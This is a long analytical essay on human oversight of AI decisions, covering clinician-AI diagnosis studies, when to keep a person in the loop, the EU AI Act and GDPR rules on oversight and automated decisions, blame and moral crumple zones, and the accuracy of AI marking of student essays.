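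In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of language models specifically and also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. The quality of clinical documents improved, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26% to 36%, and they thought these errors undermined the gain.

Despite the pooled averages, a person may still have something to add to a stronger system. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of written cases in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors, so each could compensate for the other's. A group can benefit from this even if its human members are less accurate on average, but they need to make their own diagnoses. A reviewer who has already accepted the AI's answer does not contribute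 a separate diagnosis.

### Medical AI without a doctor's review

If review often fails to improve on the system, a hospital might use the system without review. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that medicine should prepare for this. Price describes three levels of checking whether a system works. Regulators can review it centrally, a hospital can test it locally, and a doctor can judge whether it suits a particular patient. Price argues that much depends on the third level and that research shows doctors are poorly prepared for it.

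The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) sets out his argument in more detail. Many doctors lack the time and training to evaluate AI, and automation bias affects even those who have both. Some faults are also hard to notice while treating patients. One algorithm detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor could hardly have discovered this from one patient's X-ray.

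Price also argues that requiring a doctor can defeat the purpose of the technology. In an interview with Michigan Law, he imagines a tool that does something that would otherwise require an eye specialist. If a specialist must double-check its work, the tool is useless in places without one, where the alternative to unsupervised AI may be no examination at all.

He therefore wants regulators to test medical AI as an independent tool, with minimal help from clinicians. Once it is in use, he wants experts to audit random samples. People would still oversee the system, but they would not take part in individual decisions. As long as doctors remain in the loop, he wants hospitals to give them clear, limited tasks.

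Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla go further than Price in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They base their case on how good AI is becoming, whereas Price focuses mainly on doctors' limits as reviewers. They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors with AI at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They predict that such systems will probably be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

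Medical Economics describes the evidence Emanuel and colleagues use. In one study, ChatGPT o3 listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, Microsoft's diagnostic system found the right answer about four times as often as physicians, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A trial with real patients found that people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

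John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his objections to the evidence: many of the studies are simulations, and research published in *Nature* found that most patients can't communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge. Emanuel replied that the essay is a forecast for the next four years. That fairly answers doubts about the models' abilities, but it does not show that patients will get better at describing their symptoms.

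In *Hindustan Times*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites a 2026 trial in Kenya where AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. He also warns against AI-only care for Indians who can't afford a doctor. This warning is the most serious reply to Price's argument about access, because a government may treat a tool that is better than nothing today as a reason not to train the ophthalmologist. That risk doesn't justify withholding the tool from patients who have no alternative, but it is a reason to ask whether the arrangement is meant to be permanent.

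Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the essay than most of its critics do. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, but he thinks the essay neglects what doctors offer besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares doctors to doormen. As TecnoAndroid explains, people expected doormen to disappear when automatic doors arrived, but expensive apartment buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints.

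Even if the essay's forecast is right, its argument concerns only the first reason for keeping a person. A doctor who no longer improves the diagnosis could still know something the AI doesn't, help a patient choose, or take responsibility for a refusal.

### Facts the system lacks

Suppose a student answers only half of an essay question, and the system fails the essay. The lecturer remembers telling his seminar group to leave out the other half because of a printing error. The system has only the essay and the printed question, so it could not work out the right mark however well it read them.

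The reason to keep a person in this case is that the right decision depends on a fact that the system wasn't given but someone knows or can find out. That person should have a way to supply the fact, and she may not need to review any marks. If the lecturer reported the printing error before marking began, the department could have the system ignore the missing half for everyone in the group.

Price writes that the provider in the room "presumably knows the patient", and a hospital should check that this is true. A doctor at a remote centre who sees the same record as the software and never speaks to the patient has no facts to add.

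Once someone identifies a fact the system lacks, she can enter it, so an organisation should collect predictable facts at the start instead of relying on a reviewer to remember them at the end. For example, a form could ask lecturers for changes to the question, and over time it could cover most of what they know. A reviewer may still know facts that the form misses, because its designer cannot foresee everything that will matter, such as every printing error. Some facts also come to light only because a person asks an unplanned question.

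People can also overestimate what they know. Emanuel and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A department could therefore ask anyone who overrides a mark because of a fact the AI lacked to state that fact. A colleague can check "I told group 4 to skip part (b)" but not "I know this student."

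### Contested values

Some decisions remain open after everyone agrees on the facts. A patient may have an accurate diagnosis and a reliable estimate that a drug will extend his life by four months, most of them with nausea. Gupta writes that automating diagnosis does not settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even wanted.

When reasonable people would weigh the benefits and harms differently, and some person or body has the standing to choose between them, that person or body should make the choice. This may not be the professional. For the drug, it is usually the patient, and the doctor's role is to make sure he understands what he is choosing. For the essays, it is the department, which has to decide how far an original argument makes up for careless referencing. Whoever makes such a choice needs a reasoning role, because approving a recommended answer means accepting how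 someone else has already weighed the values.

An important disadvantage of personal judgement is that the result can depend on who is judging. If one lecturer prizes originality and another prizes careful referencing, two equally good essays may get 68 and 62. A system that applies the same weighting to all 300 essays would treat the students more consistently. This is a good reason not to let each lecturer apply her own values to each essay, but people can still decide the weighting that the system applies.

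When values are contested, a person therefore often needs to set the policy but does not need to decide each case. Gupta describes UpDoc, a system that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2025. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The same approach would not work for the drug that causes nausea, because no general policy can determine how much four months are worth to a particular patient.

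### An accountable decision-maker

When a university fails a student or an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, the person affected may want not only a correct decision but also someone who will explain it, listen to objections and change it if the objections are sound. The argument is that the institution owes them such a person, and that software can generate an explanation but can't take responsibility for the decision. A person should therefore be answerable for it.

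The person kept on a task needs a part in the reasoning and the power to change the decision. Few people demand an explanation for a decision in their favor, so this role can often be limited to refusals, failing grades and disputed cases. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* describes proposed US state laws that follow this pattern by requiring human review when an insurer denies coverage.

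Someone can be good at this role without being good at catching errors. Price points out that explaining results to patients kindly and double-checking those results are different tasks, and that a hospital has to say which it expects. A doctor might explain results very well and add nothing to the accuracy of the diagnosis.

The danger is that an organisation appoints someone to take the blame. Shefali Patil, a management professor quoted by Medical Economics, says that AI is shifting liability onto physicians, who must flawlessly interpret technology that its own creators can't fully explain. Price argues that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. These criticisms are right when a doctor has to approve outputs she can't assess. They are a reason to give the accountable person more understanding and control, or to hold the hospital or supplier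 responsible for what she can't control, but they don't invalidate the patient's claim to an answer.

A patient might also prefer an accurate diagnosis from software to a worse one from a doctor who can explain herself, which seems sensible for a diagnosis. But he can have both accuracy and accountability if the software makes the diagnosis and a doctor answers for what the hospital does about it. It is uncertain how much difference an accountable person makes in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

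### A skill worth keeping

The last reason to keep a person on a task is to maintain skills for future cases. An organisation will still need people who can do the work when the system fails, test whether the system is working, and teach newcomers. Bainbridge argued that such people need practice, so the organisation should give them some cases even if the system would handle those cases equally well.

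For this purpose, a lecturer has to mark essays herself instead of approving drafts. But she doesn't need to mark all 300, and a department might decide that 30 a term are enough.

The main difficulty is that this practice may harm someone else. A patient who gets a slower or less accurate diagnosis so that a doctor can keep her skills has a reasonable complaint. A hospital can reduce the problem by having her record her diagnosis first and comparing it with the system's before anyone acts on either. It could also have her practise on past cases, where no patient is waiting. But if she always knows that the system will check her, she may not practise deciding alone.

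Some skills may also stop being useful. Emanuel and colleagues treat deskilling as a further reason to expect AI alone to do better, since doctors' skills will decline as the systems improve. They compare medicine to chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But anyone can see who won a chess game, so it doesn't take a grandmaster to tell whether the computer plays well. Medicine often lacks such a clear result. Equitable Growth's *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2018) warned that doctors might become unable to audit or understand the decisions of diagnostic systems, and argued for liability rules that keep physicians meaningfully involved.

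Experiments that compare people and AI on today's tasks can't show how much skill an organisation should keep. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not show how working with AI affects learning or how well people keep their skills. A hospital that removed doctors from a task because the AI alone scored higher would be relying on evidence that doesn't measure the effect on doctors' skills.

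### Which tasks workers want to keep

Workers know which of their tasks are tedious and which depend on information the software doesn't have, so their views are useful evidence. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. For each task, workers said how much they would want AI to do it for them and how much collaboration it would need. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what AI could do. Both groups used a five-level Human Agency Scale, which measures how involved the person is rather than how much authority the machine has.

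| Level | Definition | What it could mean for the essays |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles the task entirely on its own | It formats the feedback sheets |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best | It checks references after someone sets the required style |
| H3 | The two are equal partners and outperform either alone | It drafts comments and the lecturer reworks them |
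| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | It can't mark until she supplies the criteria |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | She talks a distressed student through his result |

Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks after the survey prompted them to consider job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media were the least positive, favoring automation for 17.1% of tasks.

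In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers wanted H3 more often than any other level. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and the two groups chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. The experts thought AI agents could do most of the tasks on their own in 16 occupations, including computer programming and proofreading. Routine tasks with easily verified results tended to need less human involvement, while tasks at H5 more often involved dealing with people.

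By definition, a person and an AI working together at H3 outperform either one alone, but the pooled experiments usually didn't find this. Workers who chose H3 may not have been predicting it either, because they were asked only whether the task needed "moderate collaboration". An employer who aims for H3 shouldn't assume that an equal partnership will perform better just because staff prefer it.

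The survey also asked what a task needs to be done effectively, which covers errors and missing facts better than it covers the other reasons for keeping a person. A worker may not think about a patient's right to an explanation or the skills a trainee will need in ten years, and patients and students did not take part. Shao and colleagues add that some workers may have hidden their views for fear of losing their jobs, and that the ratings reflect the AI agents of early 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

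Preferences and capabilities can also differ between tasks within one job. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* sorted the work of an intensive care unit into six core tasks and asked data scientists and clinicians how to divide each between people and AI. Participants thought people and AI should ideally share four of the six, but only under certain conditions, such as the system being transparent and predictable.

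### From task features to a role

An organisation can start with the features of each task and then ask which of the five reasons apply. Formatting feedback sheets is easy to undo and easy to check, so it probably needs no person. Failing a student is hard to undo and depends partly on values, and the student can reasonably expect someone to answer for the decision, so it needs a lecturer who has read the essay.

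A task's features can call for different roles. If a department has to issue 300 hard-to-reverse decisions by Friday, there are enough cases to justify reviewing only a sample, but the stakes are high enough to justify judging each one. Asking one lecturer to approve all 300 would address neither the volume nor the stakes. The department could add staff, extend the deadline, or let the system release only the marks that are easy to correct. The roles in the table are therefore starting points that may change once catch rates and false override rates have been measured.

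| Feature of the task | Question to ask | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can someone undo a wrong decision before it does lasting harm? | If so, a person on the loop who handles complaints and can reverse decisions. If not, a person in the loop who judges the case before anything takes effect |
| Visibility of errors | Would a mistake show in the output itself? | If so, an approval role or an automatic check. If it shows only in the evidence, a reasoning role. If it shows only across many cases, someone who reviews the overall pattern |
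| Volume | Can people give each case enough time? | If so, a person for each case where another reason calls for one. If not, people who set limits, audit random samples and judge the cases most likely to be wrong |
| Values at stake | Would reasonable people disagree even if they knew all the facts? | A reasoning role for whoever has the standing to choose: those who set the policy, or the person affected |
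| Teaching value | Does doing the task build or maintain a skill that people will need? | A learner or practitioner who does a share of the cases before seeing the system's answer |

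## What the law asks of the person, and who is blamed

The law may require more of a lecturer, or of her university, than the role her department has chosen for her. Two European laws matter most. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that make and use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about individuals that are made without real human involvement.

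### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Act divides them between a provider and a deployer. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The company that sells the marking system is therefore a provider, and the university is a deployer.

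Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The text on the European Commission's website lists five abilities that the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

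| The overseer must be able to | For the lecturer, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it struggles with unusual arguments, and can see if its marks start to drift |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Her training covers it, and the screen reminds her |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 62 is a firm estimate or the middle of a wide range |
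| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She can mark an essay herself and enter 54 |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | She can halt the release of all 300 marks |

A lecturer could have all five abilities and still miss most of the wrong marks. Knowing about automation bias is particularly weak protection. In the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, AI-trained physicians still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The software company can put a warning on the lecturer's screen, but it doesn't control how many essays she has to review by Friday.

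### What the university must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the university. The university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to students' health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

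Article 26 doesn't mention time. A university might claim that a training session and a help desk amount to "necessary support", and the lecturer might reply that she also needs enough hours to read the essays. Her interpretation seems better, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight and she can't effectively oversee the marks for essays she doesn't have time to read. But the wording also allows the university's interpretation.

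IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about this duty tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show that the lecturer is responsible for reviewing marks, but it does not establish that she can change them.

### Which education systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including four in education. The Act's preamble (*Recital 56*, European Commission) describes these four as deciding who is admitted or assigned to an institution, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring tests for prohibited behaviour.

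The lecturer's marking system falls under the second use. In its examples, the European Commission counts a system as high-risk if it proposes grades for assignments that contribute to a final evaluation. The system is still high-risk if a lecturer approves each grade. A learning assistant that writes progress reports is also high-risk if teachers use the reports to help decide final grades. A language app that students choose for themselves and that leads to no qualification is not high-risk.

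Article 6(3) exempts some systems that play only a minor part in a decision, such as software that averages marks or sorts application files. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A system that assigns children to schools by weighing their addresses and family circumstances is therefore still high-risk.

In one of the Commission's examples, whether software is high-risk depends on whether a person judges first. Software that watches an online exam for signs of cheating is high-risk. But if a proctor already suspects a student and uses software to confirm or dismiss that suspicion, the Commission exempts the software because it considers it to be improving a human activity that is already complete. The heart-sound experiment gives a reason to doubt that the activity is complete, since some participants abandoned a correct first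 judgement. A proctor with a vague suspicion might likewise become certain once the software confirms it.

### When the rules apply

These duties do not bind universities yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those in education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

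Some systems already on the market get a grace period. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A state university that bought its marking system early might have until then, if it counts as a public authority.

Hospitals face a further uncertainty. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, for AI in products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements and products. It cannot limit the deployer's duties in Article 26 in this way.

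The Commission also published three sets of draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). It extended its consultation on them to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to a compliance vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because the guidelines deal with classification, they are unlikely to settle how much time an overseer needs.

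### Decisions without real human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

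Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it would offer little protection if one click by a member of staff took a decision outside it. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The professor who signs forty fails without opening an essay has the authority and presumably the competence, but he hasn't considered the data.

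Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. The professor is already in the loop, so his presence alone can't make his involvement meaningful.

The Court of Justice dealt with a related way around Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would say it hadn't made the decision.

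A university might create the same gap by buying interview scores from a supplier and rejecting almost everyone below 50. An admissions officer may sign each rejection, but if the score nearly always determines what he signs, the supplier's scoring could be the decision. Baum and Laux caution that whether a particular score legally counts as a decision is a separate question of interpretation. Still, the Court's reasoning resembles the working test of whether a person's decision follows the evidence or the output.

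The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement.

The UK statute itself sets the standard, whereas in the EU it comes mainly from guidelines and case law. The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, but the UK generally allows them if the organisation informs the person and lets her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK limits decisions more tightly when they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

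In both places, these particular duties don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so an organisation has a reason to describe a cursory review as a thorough one. If a student asks for a person to review his mark, the university might tell him that someone already has.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) casts doubt on the whole approach. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

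1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can tell good outputs from bad ones and override the bad ones.
3. Research indicates that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore doesn't give the protection it promises.
5. Because it seems to, it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, and it lets agencies and their suppliers shift responsibility for the harm onto the staff who were supposed to prevent it.

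The argument depends mostly on the third step. Several of the experiments on medical diagnosis support it, but in one of them a traffic-light warning improved physicians' results. People's ability to oversee a system therefore depends on the arrangement they work in. A more cautious version is that people usually oversee systems badly in the arrangements tested so far. That version still supports the fourth step wherever a policy doesn't require anyone to test the arrangement it creates.

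The fifth step concerns how institutions behave, so experiments on individual reviewers can't establish it. An agency might have adopted the same flawed algorithm without any oversight rule. Showing that the rule made adoption easier would require comparing agencies with and without such a rule.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight policies often fail but explains the failures differently. She argues that professional expertise depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected. A lecturer who can show a colleague a strange mark, or report it to someone at the software company, may oversee the system better than a participant working alone in an experiment. Banks also worries that AI erodes these relationships, because a confident answer gives a professional less reason to ask anyone else. Her essay is theoretical, but most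 of the experiments did leave colleagues out.

Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would first have to write a justification for the system, which would then go to democratic review and approval. Green's paper adds that an agency must have evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. A university could apply this by testing how many wrong marks its lecturers catch and putting the results to a governing body that includes students.

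That would take time, and a university that uses dozens of AI tools could hardly do it for each one. The governing body might also be no better at spotting a flawed system than the lecturer is at spotting a wrong mark. Its approval could then give a bad system more legitimacy than her signature did. Approval in September also wouldn't help if the system began to fail in March. A student who gets 48 would still need a person to explain the mark and reconsider it.

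This last point is compatible with Green's remedy, because he doesn't propose to abolish human review. His demand for evidence seems right even for an organisation that can't practically hold a democratic vote.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named the shifting of responsibility after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

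One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They received much of the blame, although they had not designed the panel.

The lecturer could end up in a similar position. Suppose a student successfully appeals against his mark of 48, and the university finds that the lecturer approved it in forty seconds. The supplier knew that its system penalised unusual arguments, and the head of department set the deadline, but only the lecturer's name is on the mark sheet.

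A junior doctor in her first month of night shifts may have even less control. A triage system rates a patient with abdominal pain as low risk. She is allowed to override the rating, but she would have to wake the consultant and justify her decision in writing, and eleven other patients are waiting. She accepts the rating. The patient turns out to have lost the blood supply to his gut, and his record lists the case as reviewed by a doctor.

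Neither story shows how much blame the person deserves. If the patient had told the doctor that the pain was unbearable and she had ignored him, she would have made a serious mistake of her own. Elish's idea applies when a person's blame is out of proportion to their control, so anyone who invokes it has to show what that person could have done.

Professionals may accept responsibility for AI-assisted decisions. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians maintained that they are ultimately accountable, even when they don't fully control how an AI system is developed or works. Patients consistently wanted a clearly identifiable human decision-maker. A hospital can meet that wish by naming a doctor, but this doesn't give the doctor more control over the system.

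### Whom people blame

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two linked studies, published in 2026 by Choi, Kim and colleagues, of how the public reacts when medical care injures a patient. The first compared cases involving AI, a human doctor or both. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

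The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In the "autonomous" form, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited oversight role. In the "sequential" form, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output. In the "interactive" form, the doctor made her own assessment and worked the AI's input into it. Participants who read about the interactive form held the hospital significantly less responsible and said they were less likely to complain.

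This fits the idea that people care whether a doctor reasoned about the case, since the interactive form is the closest of the three to a reasoning role. It is weaker evidence about the moral crumple zone because both measures concern the hospital. Participants may have thought the interactive arrangement was more careful, or moved some of the blame to the doctor. They were also reacting to descriptions, and an injured patient might behave differently.

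The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is reasonable advice for a hospital whose doctors do work that way. If the doctors only approve the AI's outputs, the same description might reduce complaints without improving care, and the doctors would have to defend assessments they never made.

Blame in court may depend on whether the doctor agreed with the AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if she agreed with the AI's reading than if she disagreed. Telling jurors how often the AI made errors also reduced perceived liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* tested a similar question with a fictional case in which a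 chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient after her physician accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. As the title suggests, following the advice can protect the physician.

If real juries behave like this, a doctor who doubts the AI has a selfish reason to go along with it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, and that this same person bears the consequences of doing so. The mock trials are only indirect evidence, since a real court hears expert witnesses and looks closely at the facts. But a hospital that wants its doctors to override bad advice should expect some of them to worry about being blamed. It could promise to support doctors who override the AI for good reasons, even if they turn out to be wrong.

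### What a signature needs behind it

When the lecturer signs the mark sheet, she may be promising to answer for the marks by explaining them and reopening them if a student has a good objection. She can keep that promise even for essays she hasn't read, provided she reads them when someone asks. The university might also treat her signature as proof that a wrong mark is her fault. That is a much stronger claim, and whether it is true depends on what she knew, how much time she had and what she could change.

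She needed access to the essay and the marking criteria, and to know the system's relevant weaknesses. If the supplier concealed that its system penalised unusual arguments, she can't be at fault for failing to look out for that. She could still be at fault for approving a mark without reading the essay, if she had time to.

Suppose she had 12 hours for the 300 essays and a careful reading takes 15 minutes. She could read 48 of them. She might reasonably vouch for those with her signature, but it can't mean that she judged the other 252, whatever the form's wording.

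The person must also be able to use their authority in practice. The junior doctor formally has the authority to override, but using it means waking a consultant who may be writing her reference. She is still free enough to bear some responsibility, though less than a colleague who could order the scan herself.

It is fair to object that nobody forced the lecturer to sign. If she signed that she had reviewed 300 essays when she had read only 48, she is responsible for a false assurance. The objection applies more strongly to a professor with a permanent post than to a doctor in her first month. But giving a false assurance is a different fault from giving a wrong mark, and a head of department who could do the same arithmetic shares the blame for both.

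Sterz and colleagues warned that legal liability may not follow these moral distinctions. Article 26 nevertheless takes a similar approach by making the university responsible for choosing overseers with competence, training and authority and for supporting them. Once it applies, a lecturer who lacked any of these could argue that the university's failure to meet its duty came before her own.

A university might still defend the signature as a way to make people careful, but there is little reason so far to expect it to make up for a lack of time. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the concern that doctors may feel less accountable, and so become less vigilant, when responsibility is spread over many people. But in its experiment, which analysed 96 physicians' answers to ten written cases, giving the physician full responsibility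 did not significantly improve accuracy compared with a control group. Equal responsibility made physicians' confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. Only a "dynamic" division of responsibility improved both accuracy and confidence. The cases were simulated, so nobody faced a real complaint, and a larger study might find some benefit from full responsibility.

The university could instead let the lecturer sign for the 48 essays she read, and release the other 252 marks on the department's authority, stating that the system produced them. The students who received those 252 marks would then know that they might have grounds to ask for a person to look at their work.

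## Marking, admissions and misconduct: decisions about students

If the department releases 252 marks that no lecturer has checked, the students depend entirely on how well the AI system marks. AI systems can also draft feedback, sort applications and flag suspected cheating. Mistakes in these tasks harm students in different ways, and staff can spot some far more easily than others.

### Short answers and essays

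AI systems mark best when a question has a definite answer. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers from mock versions of GCSEs, the national exams that UK pupils sit at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer, so the researchers could test whether AI models agreed with the examiners as closely as the examiners agreed with each other. Across five subjects, the models mostly agreed well with the examiners' consensus.

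Even when an AI marker agrees closely with a human one, small differences can change results at grade boundaries. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compares an AI agent with a human marker on 20 handwritten university exams. The correlation between their totals was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the totals rose and fell in perfect step. But the agent gave 0.68 marks more on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.01), which can move a student just below a boundary into the higher grade.

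Essays are much harder for these systems to mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on several kinds of physics work. It measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two markers put the work in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.83 for scientific plots and above 0.6 for structured questions, although older AI models had written the answers to those questions. It was close to zero for 275 essays, grouped into 55 scripts.

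Showing the models sample essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve how they ranked the essays. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who awards the same five marks in reverse order gets the average exactly right but gives the best essay the lowest mark. A department therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that its marks match lecturers' marks on average.

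Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested three models from early 2026 on 761 psychology assignments. The best single model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Earlier studies they cite found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers on comparable work. The best model at Cambridge therefore agreed with the lecturers about as well as some lecturers agree with each other, but the best models at the other two universities fell just below that range. At Manchester Metropolitan, each model put little more than a third of the assignments in the same degree class as the human marker.

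All three models also pulled marks towards the low 60s. The examples in this table apply the average difference to a single mark.

| Human mark | Average difference in the AI's mark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 higher | 45 becomes about 57 |
| 50 to 59 | 2.9 higher | 55 becomes about 58 |
| 60 to 64 | 1.7 lower | 62 becomes about 60 |
| 65 to 69 | 3.9 lower | 67 becomes about 63 |
| 70 and above (First) | 11.9 lower | 75 becomes about 63 |

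Some of this compression would happen with any second marker. The assignments with the lowest human marks include some that the first marker judged too harshly, and a second marker would tend to raise those. If two lecturers' marks were equally spread out and had a correlation of 0.47, a ten-point gap in the first lecturer's marks would average 4.7 points in the second's. In the AI's marks, the gap was between 2.5 and 3 points, so ordinary disagreement between markers doesn't explain all of the compression.

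Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably beat the best single model, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Telling the models to counter the compression did not improve any of them. Giving them the full marking criteria didn't help either, and made one model's marks substantially worse.

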